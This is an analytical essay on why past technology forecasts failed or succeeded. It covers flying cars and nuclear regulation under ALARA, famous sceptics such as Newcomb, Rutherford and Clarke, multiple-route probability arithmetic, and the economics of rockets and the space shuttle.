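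The pattern in Hall's sample doesn't show that institutions were to blame either. Machines that use a lot of energy also tend to be heavy, dangerous and expensive to test, so undiscovered engineering problems should affect them most. Agar and Rickover would have predicted much the same pattern. Hall also did the scoring himself, and some cases don't fit the pattern well. Communications satellites succeeded although they need rockets, and it isn't obvious that an undersea city would use much energy.

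### One failed premise

Similarly, Wang noticed that many of the old *Popular Mechanics* forecasts that failed might have come true if energy had become extremely cheap. Many people in the 1950s expected that to happen once the country adopted nuclear power. Wang therefore asks how much the forecasts failed because of that one mistaken expectation.

If Wang is right, counting failures overstates how often forecasters went wrong. If 20 forecasts failed and 12 of them depended on cheap energy, those 12 are closer to one mistake than to 12. They are also little evidence of whether the forecasters misjudged aircraft or undersea construction. Each forecast in effect described what would follow if energy became very cheap, and it remains untested because energy never did.

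Flying cars may be one of the 12. Transport Geography's *The Flying Car Concept, 1951* gives their energy use per passenger as a main reason they are unlikely to spread. Hall would reply that cheap nuclear power would have solved that, but cheap energy helps only where energy is the main obstacle. The magazine's 1951 personal helicopter was supposed to burn "dime-a-gallon stove oil", so its fuel was already cheap. Even with free fuel, its owners would have had to learn to fly. Cheap energy would not have created demand for sawdust cookies either.

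Wang's suggestion also leaves open whether forecasters overlooked something that was bound to make nuclear power expensive, or institutions made a cheap technology expensive.

### How a safety rule could absorb every saving

In *ALARA*, Jack Devanney argues that institutions held back nuclear power, and describes how. In 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear plants, proposed that plants keep radiation exposures "as low as practicable". The rule became formal policy in 1975, reworded to "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA.

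Devanney's argument depends on how regulators interpret "reasonably achievable". Devanney says that in practice they require any reduction in exposure the plant can afford, instead of stopping when a reduction would cost more than the harm it prevents. A plant can afford a reduction as long as its electricity still costs no more than its competitors', so any price advantage over coal leaves room for more safety spending. The table illustrates this with invented prices in dollars per megawatt-hour.

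| | Coal power | Nuclear before the extra safety spending | Extra spending required | Nuclear after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Engineers design a cheaper reactor | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Coal becomes more expensive | 80 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Coal becomes cheap again | 50 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

In the second row, the cheaper reactor benefits neither its designers nor their customers, so there is no reason to invest in the next one. The last row also assumes that regulators add requirements but don't withdraw them. Devanney thinks this happened when fossil fuel prices soared in the 1970s and coal became cheaper after 1980.

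Devanney makes the same argument about running costs. A typical American plant of one gigawatt has 700 or more staff. In Spain, three plants of that size normally employed 850 people in total, and when the COVID-19 pandemic kept non-essential workers at home, 120 people kept all three running. But a plant can postpone maintenance and training for a few months, not for years, so 120 is probably too few for normal operation.

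The argument fails if regulators weigh costs against benefits, and officially they do. According to Energy Central's *NRC considers eliminating half-century-old radiation standard*, the current US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), compares the cost of reducing radiation doses with the estimated dollar value of the health benefits. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions against the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") standard, reasoning that it required plants to take reasonable measures, not to reach the lowest possible dose.

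In July 2026, however, the NRC proposed to drop ALARA while keeping its limits on radiation exposure for workers and the public. It conceded that people had often applied its standards "without a reasonable stopping point". It also said that plants are generally willing to spend far more to avoid a given dose than the commission's own benchmark. This supports Devanney's claim that the spending had no clear limit, but it doesn't show that the limit was the price of coal.

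The NRC estimates that the change would save the whole industry only $9.53 million a year. The country has about 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, which produces nearly 800 million megawatt-hours a year if it runs 90% of the time, so even if power plants received all the savings, they would save little more than one cent per megawatt-hour. Devanney, whose estimates appear in AI Impacts' *Nuclear power*, puts the cost of nuclear electricity at $70 to $120 per megawatt-hour and thinks better rules could bring it down to $30 or $40. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist quoted in Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), calls the NRC's expected savings "quite small" and thinks they could disappear if workers wanted more pay for higher doses.

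Devanney could reasonably reply that most of a reactor's cost is in building it, and that dropping a rule can't recover what owners have already spent on concrete and pipework. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that large existing plants would change little but that companies designing smaller reactors could move faster (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The estimate is therefore good evidence against the claim about running costs, at least for this rule, but weak evidence about construction costs.

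### Should forecasters have expected the rules?

Lack of permission is itself an obstacle. Anyone who predicted that families would own flying cars by 1990 was also predicting that governments would allow it, so the governments' refusal does not excuse the forecast.

Hall replies that nothing in the record suggested institutions would block flying cars. Until about 1980, Hall says, forecasters usually expected too much social change and too little technological change. Governments had also let millions of people drive cars, and Hall thinks the rules and attitudes of recent decades would have suppressed the private car if they had existed in 1910. In 1955, an outside view based on cars would have predicted that governments would allow flying cars too.

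On this view, the forecasters were not careless, but their dates were still wrong, and any correction for past errors has to include the unavoidable ones. Some of the change was also predictable. McCluskey suggests that people demand more safety as they get richer because they can afford it. The forecasters expected Americans to become much richer, so they had some reason to expect stricter rules.

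### Other countries

Noah Smith, reviewing Hall's book for Asia Times, agrees that the United States regulated nuclear power too heavily but doubts that lighter rules would have made energy abundant. If American rules made reactors expensive, countries with different rules should have cheap ones. France has produced most of its electricity from nuclear power since the 1980s, yet electricity there costs 28 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 18 cents in the United States. China is willing to build reactors and has controlled their cost better than most countries, but reactors there are no cheaper than they were in 2010.

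The French comparison is weak because household electricity prices include taxes and the cost of the grid. More generally, as McDermott notes, countries around the world adopted the ALARA principle, so France and the United States were not independent tests of it. High costs in both could come from a shared rule or a shared engineering problem. China is harder for Hall and Devanney to explain. Smith observes that its government ignores environmental campaigners when it wants to, yet it is building solar power much faster than nuclear, apparently because solar is cheaper.

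### Weak demand

Hall treats the levelling off of American energy use as a sign that something held the country back, but Smith thinks people may have wanted other things. American output per person has grown by 40% since 2000 while energy use per person has fallen, and since about 1970 Americans have spent more on services than on goods. Smith makes the same point about flying cars, which would beat both cars and airliners only on trips of about 150 to 500 miles. Few people make such trips often enough to justify buying one.

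Hall replies that efficiency was always part of the curve, and that the largest relative gains came in the 18th century, when James Watt's steam engine replaced Thomas Newcomen's. More efficient computers have greatly helped people who work with them, but have done little for waitresses and truck drivers. As for the trips, Hall expects that faster travel would create new destinations, as cars did. Smith answers that nobody would build the destinations before flying cars could reach them, or buy flying cars before the destinations existed.

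Prices offer a rough way to decide between the two explanations. Restricted supply should raise the price of energy as use falls, while weaker demand should lower both. The 1970s fit Hall's account, since fossil fuel prices soared as energy use levelled off. Later decades fit it less well. By Devanney's account, coal is now as cheap as it has ever been and fracking cut the price of natural gas by two thirds, but energy use per person did not start rising again. Cheap fuel evidently wasn't enough to restart growth, although this evidence is inconclusive because pollution rules made coal harder to use than its price suggests.

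### Evidence that could separate the two views

The claim that institutions blocked a technology needs testing because it can excuse almost any failure. Hall, for example, says that rival researchers stifled cold fusion, a supposed way to get fusion energy without extreme temperatures. Smith points out that public and private backers in several countries have spent tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion without reproducing the original result.

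The cleanest test would compare the same design under different rules. Costs should differ sharply from place to place if the rules are the problem, whereas undiscovered problems with the design should appear everywhere. Hall, an aircraft owner, offers one such comparison, saying that any part costs ten times as much if it goes into an aeroplane that needs official certification. But homemade aircraft avoid much of that cost, and although many owners fly them, they have not become common family transport. Cheaper parts alone would not have been enough, because pilots still need training and somewhere to land.

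Another test compares costs before and after a rule changes. Supporters of the institutional view disagree about when costs began to rise. Lang (2017), in *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's*, finds that reactor costs fell until 1967 and then rose in seven countries, while *Your Book Review* says they rose after 1977, when the United States created its Department of Energy. Lang's date is four years before anyone proposed ALARA, although reactors begun in the late 1960s were still under construction when ALARA arrived. Other things changed at about the same time. A court ruling in 1971 led the Atomic Energy Commission to suspend licensing for 18 months, and in *Nuclear is Too Costly*, Devanney says that the boom after the oil crisis also made the industry lose control of its costs. American orders had dried up by 1975, before coal became cheaper, so the last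 row of the table can't explain why they stopped.

Even if costs clearly rose after a new rule, the rule might not be the real obstacle, because regulators sometimes write rules in response to problems that engineers have just discovered. A rule against a cladding that corrodes would make a reactor more expensive, but the obstacle would be the corrosion. So it matters whether the danger is real. For ALARA, that depends on whether very low doses of radiation cause cancer, which the NRC says is extremely hard to measure because cancer has other causes. Nuclear News reports that two large continuing studies of radiation workers have so far found some cancer risks rising in proportion to dose, even at low doses. If those findings hold up, some of the spending bought real protection, and the dispute is over how much that protection was worth.

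The NRC's proposal may eventually provide a better test. It was not yet final in late August, when *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported on it. If the commission adopts it, Devanney's argument implies that reactors designed afterwards will cost much less to build than similar ones designed before, and that later improvements will lower prices for customers. The government is changing many other nuclear rules at the same time, so a fall in costs would be stronger evidence for the institutional view in general than for Devanney's explanation. If costs stayed high under the new rules, that would cast doubt on both.

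## The view that forecasters overestimate obstacles as often

Forecasters have also declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them. People who stress these cases doubt that forecasts lean towards optimism. They argue that engineers often find a way round obstacles that looked insurmountable, so any list of future obstacles will include some that never matter.

### Clarke's two failures

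Clarke (1962), in *Hazards of Prophecy*, two chapters of *Profiles of the Future*, sorted wrong claims of impossibility into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, forecasters have all the relevant facts but can't accept the conclusion. In a failure of imagination, they reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for decisive facts that are still undiscovered.

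Most of Clarke's examples of failures of nerve come from spaceflight. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that each gram of a projectile needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500. He concluded that a shot at the Moon was basically impossible. But the explosive doesn't have to escape with the payload, so ten grams or more can burn near the ground to launch one gram. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that carrying one pound to the Moon and back would take a rocket weighing a million tons. Clarke put the real figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he had assumed such slow acceleration that the rocket wasted most of its fuel working against gravity.

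Clarke's first example of a failure of imagination was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. Astronomers later found out with the spectroscope, which spreads starlight into its colours and reveals the chemical elements that produced it. Clarke thought forecasts should leave room for discoveries nobody can anticipate, though he didn't blame Comte for failing to imagine the instrument.

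Clarke concluded that people will achieve anything theoretically possible "if it is desired greatly enough". This claim sets no date, and its condition covers both cost and demand, so Concorde doesn't contradict it. One of Clarke's own examples fits the opposing view, that forecasters more often overlook obstacles. The mathematician Charles Babbage understood the principles of an automatic computer by about 1819 and spent £17,000 of government money trying to build one. But nobody could yet make the parts precisely enough, and such machines arrived only in the 1940s.

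Clarke also counts Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, as badly wrong. In December 1945 Bush told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket with an atomic warhead was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union first flew a missile over roughly that range in August 1957, nearly 12 years later, which arguably counts as "many years".

Clarke was also writing at a time when sceptics were easy to mock. The Arthur C. Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke* dates the first essays behind the book to 1958, the year after the first satellite, Sputnik. Palko attributes the optimism of 1970 to recent success, and the same explanation could apply to Clarke.

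### Newcomb's flying machine

The most famous of these sceptics is the American astronomer Simon Newcomb. In a magazine essay reprinted in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he argued that "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could not carry people long distances through the air. He thought a new discovery might make this possible. Today in Science History dates the essay to 22 October 1903, exactly eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. Quartz overstates his claim in a list of failed predictions, which says he demonstrated that heavier-than-air flight was physically impossible, and it wrongly describes the weekly magazine as an academic journal.

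The main obstacle Newcomb cited was a law of scale. If a designer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. Two years earlier, he had concluded in *Is the Airship Coming?* that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

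The law is correct, but lift also rises with the square of the speed. The doubled machine can therefore stay up if it flies about 1.41 times as fast:

4 × 1.41² ≈ 8

Newcomb wrote that a surface moving fast enough could bear any weight. He also accepted Alexander Graham Bell's suggestion that a designer could use many small wings instead of enlarging one. But he didn't see how a fast machine could land. He wrote that once the pilot stops, "he falls a dead mass". Yet Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in Germany in the 1890s and landed safely from nearly all of them.

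Newcomb also asked for a metal that didn't exist. A sheet of it 20 metres square and one millimetre thick would have to be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet that size would weigh about 1.1 tons, but it would sag. The Wrights didn't need the metal, because they stretched cloth over a wooden frame and braced it with wire.

Popular accounts, including Quartz's, say that Newcomb overlooked the light petrol engine. He did consider only steam and electricity, but engine weight was a weaker objection than it sounds. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* had described a prize-winning steam engine, built by John Stringfellow in the 1860s, that weighed 16 pounds and produced one horsepower. The Wrights' petrol engine produced 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds, which is 15 pounds per horsepower. (Stringfellow's figure probably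 leaves out water and fuel, and making a large engine is harder.)

The Wrights' longest flight in 1903 lasted 59 seconds, so it didn't strictly refute Newcomb's claim about long distances. Longer flights did so a few years later. When Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* mentioned Newcomb's claim.

### Rockets in a vacuum and power from atoms

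In January 1920 a *New York Times* editorial mocked the physicist Robert Goddard for suggesting that a rocket could reach the Moon. Its writer believed that a rocket needs air to push against and so can't accelerate in space, but the gas a rocket expels pushes it forwards with or without air. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, Goddard had demonstrated this in vacuum experiments in 1916 and described them in the paper that led to the editorial. The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

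*In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* reproduces the full editorial, which is less absolute than its reputation suggests. The writer thought the rocket could be used to explore the upper atmosphere and admitted that it "may reach the moon" if it gained enough speed before leaving the air. The episode is also poor evidence about expert judgement, because a journalist was contradicting the expert.

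Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, warned at a meeting in September 1933 that people who looked for power in the transformation of atoms were talking "moonshine". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, gives little explanation for the warning. *The Times* of London included his reason, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes. Physicists were then splitting nuclei by firing protons at them. One collision could release far more energy than the proton carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the process as a whole lost energy.

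Rutherford was right about single reactions (Europhysics News, 2011). A chain reaction avoids the problem because each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others, so nobody has to supply a new particle each time. The newspaper article *Source of Power* explained this to the public in June 1939. By its figures, splitting uranium by bombardment alone took about 50,000 times as much energy as it released.

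James Chadwick had already made one necessary discovery in 1932, when he identified the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory. The *Nature* report includes a prediction, shortly before the moonshine warning, that neutrons will be very powerful research tools. The physicist Leo Szilard, who disliked the warning, thought of a neutron chain reaction before the end of 1933. But nobody knew of an element that would sustain one until chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938.

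Rutherford's speech may not reflect what he expected. Backreaction cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford suspected neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the possibility to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes his fear that the energy would become available before people had learned to live in peace.

### Pessimists who did the work themselves

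In 1908 Wilbur Wright told a French audience that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903. The obstacle in 1901 was that their new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested around 200 wing shapes and found that part of the problem was a standard figure for air pressure, in use since the 18th century, which was about 50% too high.

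Following Rickover's advice to trust worried builders would have been a mistake in 1901, when Wilbur Wright predicted that people would not fly for fifty years. He and his brother flew in 1903.

Enrico Fermi's estimate of the odds of a nuclear chain reaction is a less clear case, because a single outcome can't show that it was a mistake. In early 1939, soon after the news that uranium could split, Fermi told colleagues that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. When they pressed him for a number, he said 10%, as Szilard later recalled. No one yet knew whether each split nucleus released enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. By the spring, experiments in New York and Paris had found that it released more than one, and in December 1942 Fermi's team ran the first reactor.

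### The sceptics nobody remembers

Lists of mistaken sceptics are as selective as collections of failed predictions. If sceptics dismiss 100 proposed inventions and ten of them eventually work, the sceptics were right 90% of the time, but histories of technology will quote the ten mistakes.

People remember Newcomb for his mistaken doubts about the flying machine, but his 1901 article also defends sceptics who were right. Some years earlier, Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called this absurd. Newcomb sided with the scientists because rain needs moist air from somewhere else, and explosives could no more bring that air than they could raise the tide in New York Harbor.

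Clarke's First Law fails for the same reason. It holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Clarke supported it with striking examples of scientists who were wrong, and did not count the claims of impossibility that held up, such as elderly physicists' rejections of perpetual motion machines.

The famous cases therefore show only that competent people sometimes overestimate an obstacle, not that forecasters do so as often as they overlook one. In the original documents, Newcomb and Rutherford both described real difficulties, but only for particular methods, and other people succeeded with different ones.

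### One route is enough

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Technology Forecasting*, thinks critics very commonly make the mistake of finding a step that probably won't work and concluding that nobody will reach the goal. But a goal is out of reach only if every route to it fails. A critic could have proved that the Wrights' methods would never lead to flight like a bird's without showing that people couldn't fly. Similarly, vacuum tubes could not keep shrinking, for good physical reasons, but computers kept getting smaller because engineers switched to transistors.

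The fault-tree experiment lends this some support. People give too little weight to the category for everything unlisted, a tendency that *Foibles of Human Decision Making* (2018), a set of lecture notes from Technion, calls the "catch-all underestimation bias". A critic who lists three routes and rejects them all may likewise underrate the chance that an unlisted fourth would work. However, the participants were judging causes of failure, so extending the result to unlisted routes is a guess.

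The arithmetic is the reverse of the ten-step chain, in which likely steps made an unlikely route. Suppose a goal has five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A forecaster who checked the routes one at a time would call every one unlikely, although the goal itself is likely.

The result changes if one obstacle can block all five routes. In the table, each route still has a 20% chance on its own, but more and more of the risk comes from the shared obstacle.

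| Chance of overcoming the shared obstacle | Chance that each route then works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| No shared obstacle | 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 40% | 46% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |

If all routes share an obstacle, the chance of reaching the goal can't exceed the chance of overcoming that obstacle, however many routes there are. In the last row, five routes give no higher chance of success than one.

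One of Gwern's main examples is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. It pursued several ways of enriching uranium, and also built reactors to make plutonium. All of these depended on the question that Fermi was unsure about in early 1939. Suppose there were five ways to make the material and each had a 20% chance if the neutrons turned out to be sufficient. With Fermi's 10% for the neutrons, the chance of success was

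0.1 × 0.67 ≈ 0.07

The neutron measurements would have raised that from 7% to 67% without any progress on the five methods.

The Manhattan Project's enrichment methods began as alternatives, but by 1945 engineers were running three of them in sequence, with each plant feeding the next, to get enough uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Gwern says that the Manhattan and Apollo projects could try several methods because money was not a constraint. When a project is short of money, all its methods depend on the same limited budget.

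Enthusiasts can misuse this calculation as easily as sceptics can misuse the chain. If they count five versions of one design as five independent routes, they will calculate a 67% chance of success when the right answer may be close to 20%.

### Clarke's relay satellites

In the October 1945 issue of *Wireless World*, Clarke proposed that satellites could relay radio and television around the world. This was exploratory engineering, the practice of working out from known physics whether and how a future technology could be built, without predicting when.

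The farther a satellite is from the Earth, the longer it takes to complete an orbit. If *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Earth's mass and *T* the time the Earth takes to turn once, a satellite keeps pace with the ground at a distance from the Earth's centre of

*r* = (*GMT*² / 4π²)^(1/3) ≈ 42,200 km

A geostationary satellite stays above one spot on the equator. From that height it has a line of sight to places up to 81 degrees away around the globe, so three satellites spaced 120 degrees apart can cover everything except the regions around the poles.

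Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) puts Clarke about 19 years ahead of his time. In 1964 the American satellite Syncom 3 entered geostationary orbit and relayed television from the Tokyo Olympics. By 1969, satellites over all three major oceans provided nearly global coverage. Clarke correctly predicted the orbit, the number of satellites and their purpose.

But Clarke imagined his satellites as crewed space stations that rockets would supply regularly. Electronics then relied on vacuum tubes that burned out, so somebody would presumably have had to replace them. The transistor, invented in 1947, helped make unattended satellites practical, and nobody has lived in geostationary orbit. Clarke also expected atomic-powered rockets within about 20 years, but chemical rockets were enough to launch the satellites.

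In a letter to the same magazine in February 1945, Clarke had guessed that such satellites were perhaps half a century away, but they arrived about 30 years sooner than that. He had wrongly assumed that they would need a crew, and leaving it out was part of what let engineers build them earlier. His plan therefore included an unnecessary step, whereas Agar's theory is about plans that leave out necessary ones.

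One success doesn't show how often this kind of work succeeds. Epoch AI says it chose its examples to make a point, and that the record might look far worse if people could see all the failed attempts.

### How many routes, and what they share

Agar and Gwern could accept each other's arithmetic, but they would disagree about how many independent routes lead to any particular technology and whether all of those routes share a bottleneck.

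Gwern agrees that some obstacles cannot be avoided. A law of physics can rule out every route to a goal, and some technologies include a step that has only one plausible solution. Gwern compares two ways of producing a human genome with many chosen traits. One is to select embryos over many generations in the laboratory, which requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. Probably only one procedure for this is effective, so the whole method depends on it. The other is to build the genome from its chemical units, which researchers can join in several ways. Gwern therefore expects the second method to succeed first, although the first had a considerable head start.

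The number of routes also depends on how broadly the forecaster states the goal. People could get into the air by balloon, glider, aeroplane or helicopter. There are far fewer routes to cheap supersonic travel across the Atlantic, because every supersonic airliner has to pay for the fuel to overcome the extra drag. Forecasts of broad goals should therefore be more reliable than forecasts of particular machines.

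Past failures can help show whether routes share an obstacle. If the five routes are independent, the failure of one leaves each of the others with a 20% chance of success. With the numbers in the table's third row, one failure cuts that chance from 20% to 5%, because the shared obstacle is the most likely cause. A run of failures with the same cause is therefore a much worse sign for the remaining routes than a run with different causes.

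Newcomb relied on earlier failures as evidence when he argued that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover something wholly new. But petrol motors had been growing lighter and more efficient, as the engineer Octave Chanute observed in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces. Most of the failed attempts at flight came before those motors and the Wrights' wind-tunnel measurements, so they were weak evidence against a machine that used both.

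## Rockets: did forecasters miss physics, cost or demand?

People reached orbit and the Moon at least as early as the boldest forecasters of the 1950s expected, but the cheap and frequent launches those forecasters also expected did not follow. They therefore probably missed an obstacle to routine spaceflight rather than to reaching space in the first place.

### The rocket equation

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published a formula for how fast a rocket can go. He used it to argue that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen could leave the Earth. If the rocket expels gas at a speed *v*, and burning all its propellant reduces its mass from *m*₀ to *m*₁, its own speed rises by

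Δ*v* = *v* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rearranging the formula gives the mass ratio that a rocket needs:

*m*₀ / *m*₁ = e^(Δ*v* / *v*)

Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance on the way up. Kerosene and similar dense fuels give an exhaust speed of about 3.0 km/s, and hydrogen gives about 4.4 km/s:

e^(9.4 / 3.0) ≈ 23

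e^(9.4 / 4.4) ≈ 8.5

A kerosene rocket must therefore weigh 23 times as much at launch as on arrival, so its tanks, engines and cargo together can make up only about 4% of the launch weight, compared with about 12% for a hydrogen rocket.

These margins explain why rockets have stages. Suppose the tanks and engines weigh 6% as much as the propellant. The kerosene rocket burns 22 tons of propellant for every ton that reaches orbit, but the tanks and engines for that much propellant weigh 1.32 tons, so the rocket can't reach orbit even without cargo. If designers split it into two stages that each supply half the speed, and drop the first when it is empty, about 2.6% of the launch weight can reach orbit as cargo.

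Staging makes orbit possible, but a rocket that drops its stages into the sea loses most of its hardware. Recovering the stages takes wings, heat shields or spare propellant, and each extra ton on the last stage reduces the cargo by a ton. Rocket engineers knew this long before they made their forecasts.

### Fuel for Mars

In *The Mars Project*, published in the early 1950s, von Braun used the same physics to plan an expedition of ten ships and 70 people. Three-stage ferry rockets would make 950 flights to carry everything into Earth orbit. Each would burn 5,583 tons of propellant to lift about 40 tons of cargo. Von Braun estimated that the propellant for all the flights would cost $500 million, which gives a fuel cost per kilogram of cargo of

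$500 million / (950 × 40,000 kg) ≈ $13

Each ton of cargo needed about 140 tons of propellant, but the propellant cost less than ten cents a kilogram.

Fuel made up very little of the cost of real launches. By 1969 the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, could put cargo into orbit for about $1,000 a pound, or $2,200 a kilogram. Von Braun's $13 would have been less than 1% of that, even after inflation. Theurer, who had worked on the shuttle as an operations planner, explains in *Space Shuttle* (1976) that most of the money paid for the labour of building and testing each rocket, which then fell into the ocean.

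*Man on the Moon: The Journey* (von Braun, 1952) estimated that a first lunar expedition would cost $500 million, of which $300 million would go to propellant. The estimate excluded a $4 billion space station and presumably the cost of developing the ferries. Propellant could be 60% of the cost only if the ferries flew many times with very little work between flights. Von Braun could use the rocket equation to calculate how much propellant to buy, but not how many people he would need to inspect and repair a used rocket.

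### The dates in *Collier's*

Von Braun's plans reached the public through *Collier's*, an American weekly that ran a series on spaceflight from March 1952 to April 1954. The editors wrote that engineers could already specify the rocket and space station and needed only "time (about ten years), money and authority", according to Centauri Dreams' *Collier’s* (2012). The forecast therefore depended on someone paying for it.

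The forecast in the series can look better than it was because von Braun used "satellite" to mean a large crewed station. io9's *The Great 1952 Space Program That Almost Was* gives 1963 as the date for an "artificial satellite", six years after Sputnik's launch, but that date was for the station. The plan also included a small uncrewed satellite carrying three monkeys, but only as a preliminary step. The first crewed station, the Soviet Salyut 1, reached orbit in 1971, eight years later than forecast.

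| Forecast | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A large crewed space station (1952) | 1962–1967 | A station for three people in 1971 |
| Fifty people on the Moon for six weeks (1952) | By 1977 | Two people for less than a day in 1969 |
| People in orbit (1958) | 1960–1963 | Yuri Gagarin in 1961 |
| People on Mars (1954) | 2054 or later | Not yet |

The range for the station combines the magazine's estimate of ten years with the "ten or fifteen" that the National Academies attribute to von Braun. The forecast of people in orbit comes from a March 1958 newspaper report, *Manned Satellite Predicted*. For the Moon, io9 gives 1964, but von Braun wrote in his article only that the project could be finished within 25 years.

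The Mars date is the most surprising, because von Braun had planned that expedition in the most detail. His plan was exploratory engineering, like Clarke's relay satellites. He used only known technology, reasoning that if such a ship could reach Mars, later ships could only be better. Although he had shown that the trip was feasible, he did not conclude that it was near. In 1954 he told *Collier's* readers that people would certainly go, but "it will be a century or more" before they were ready, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Wernher von Braun’s Martian Chronicles*. He thought scientists first had to learn much more about the physical and mental strain of the journey and the dangers of the planet.

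Other people evidently did expect spaceflight soon. In a cover story on space travel, Time reported that "practical rocket men" feared their cautious first steps would disappoint an "oversold public".

### What the plan left out

The planetary scientist Jeffrey Bell lists what went wrong with the *Collier's* programme in *The Von Braun Master Plan* (2003). The programme's space station was supposed to orbit at 1,075 miles, inside a belt of intense radiation. Nobody knew about the belt until Explorer 1, the first American satellite, discovered it in 1958. It was a truly hidden obstacle, but later stations avoided it by flying lower.

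Automation did more to weaken the case for a crewed station. The crew were supposed to photograph enemy territory, watch the weather, relay messages and run a telescope, but uncrewed satellites now do nearly all of this. Like Clarke, von Braun assumed that the electronics would need a crew to repair them, and cameras at the time also needed film. Better electronics have since removed much of the reason to send people.

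Bell calculates that by the shuttle's first flight, the United States had spent about 15 times von Braun's estimate on rockets and spaceflight and still had no comparable station. That comparison is unfair to von Braun, because more than half of the money went to military rocket technology. Bell's point about the flight rate is stronger. Von Braun's plan called for four launches a day, about 200 times the rate the shuttle achieved.

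### Why engineers expected a cheap shuttle

The space shuttle was the first serious attempt to make launches routine. In October 1969 George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at the US space agency NASA, set a goal of cutting launch costs from $1,000 a pound to between $20 and $50. *The Space Shuttle Decision*, the National Space Society's history of the programme, includes much more optimistic views. Max Hunter of the aerospace company Lockheed proposed 95 flights a year at $7 a pound, and thought that at $5 the Hilton family would build a hotel in orbit. Francis Clauser, an engineering dean, expected ordinary citizens to be able to afford a trip to the Moon. Such prices would also have suited people planning mines and settlements in space.

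These engineers had evidence. The X-15, a reusable rocket plane, made 198 powered flights between 1959 and 1968, and crews could prepare one to fly again in as little as six working days. A test engine of the type used in the Saturn V's upper stages had started 103 times and run for six and a half hours without an overhaul. Airlines were developing computers that could diagnose faults during a flight, and NASA hoped such systems would replace much of the Saturn V's ground crew of 20,000.

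However, the X-15 flew at only about a quarter of orbital speed. A vehicle returning from orbit must shed roughly 15 times as much energy per kilogram, mostly as heat. The shuttle's engines were also supposed to run at more than three times the chamber pressure of the engine that had lasted so well. The engineers took an outside view, but their reference class was easier machines.

Mueller named three critical problems: the engines, a reusable heat shield, and a system that would keep maintenance cheap by checking the vehicle. He suspected that the third would be the hardest.

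### A saving that depended on traffic

The White House budget office wanted to know whether the shuttle would pay for itself. It insisted on discounting later savings at 10% a year, so a dollar saved in 1980 was worth only 42 cents in 1971. The shuttle would cost billions in the 1970s and save money only in the 1980s, so it needed a great many flights to break even.

NASA hired Mathematica, a consulting firm founded by economist Oskar Morgenstern, to do the calculation. In May 1971 the firm reported that a fully reusable shuttle would break even with 506 flights between 1978 and 1990, or 39 a year. The planners' main list of missions had 736 flights. Each additional flight would cost $4.6 million.

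Even with 736 flights, cheaper launches alone couldn't justify the shuttle. It was so expensive to develop that launches would cost $18.3 billion with the shuttle and $14.7 billion with existing rockets, before discounting. The predicted saving came from the satellites. Manufacturers could use cheap standard parts if weight no longer mattered much and astronauts could repair satellites in orbit or bring them home. This would save almost $18 billion and turn the loss into a gain of $14 billion.

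Potential customers were unenthusiastic about the shuttle. Joseph McGolrick, a NASA manager, recalled that satellite operators did not want their old satellites back because the satellites were "effectively, garbage". He also described NASA's first estimates, made before it hired Mathematica, as a subjective search for numbers that would justify the shuttle. Theurer, who saw the process from the inside, thought the later cost estimates were honest.

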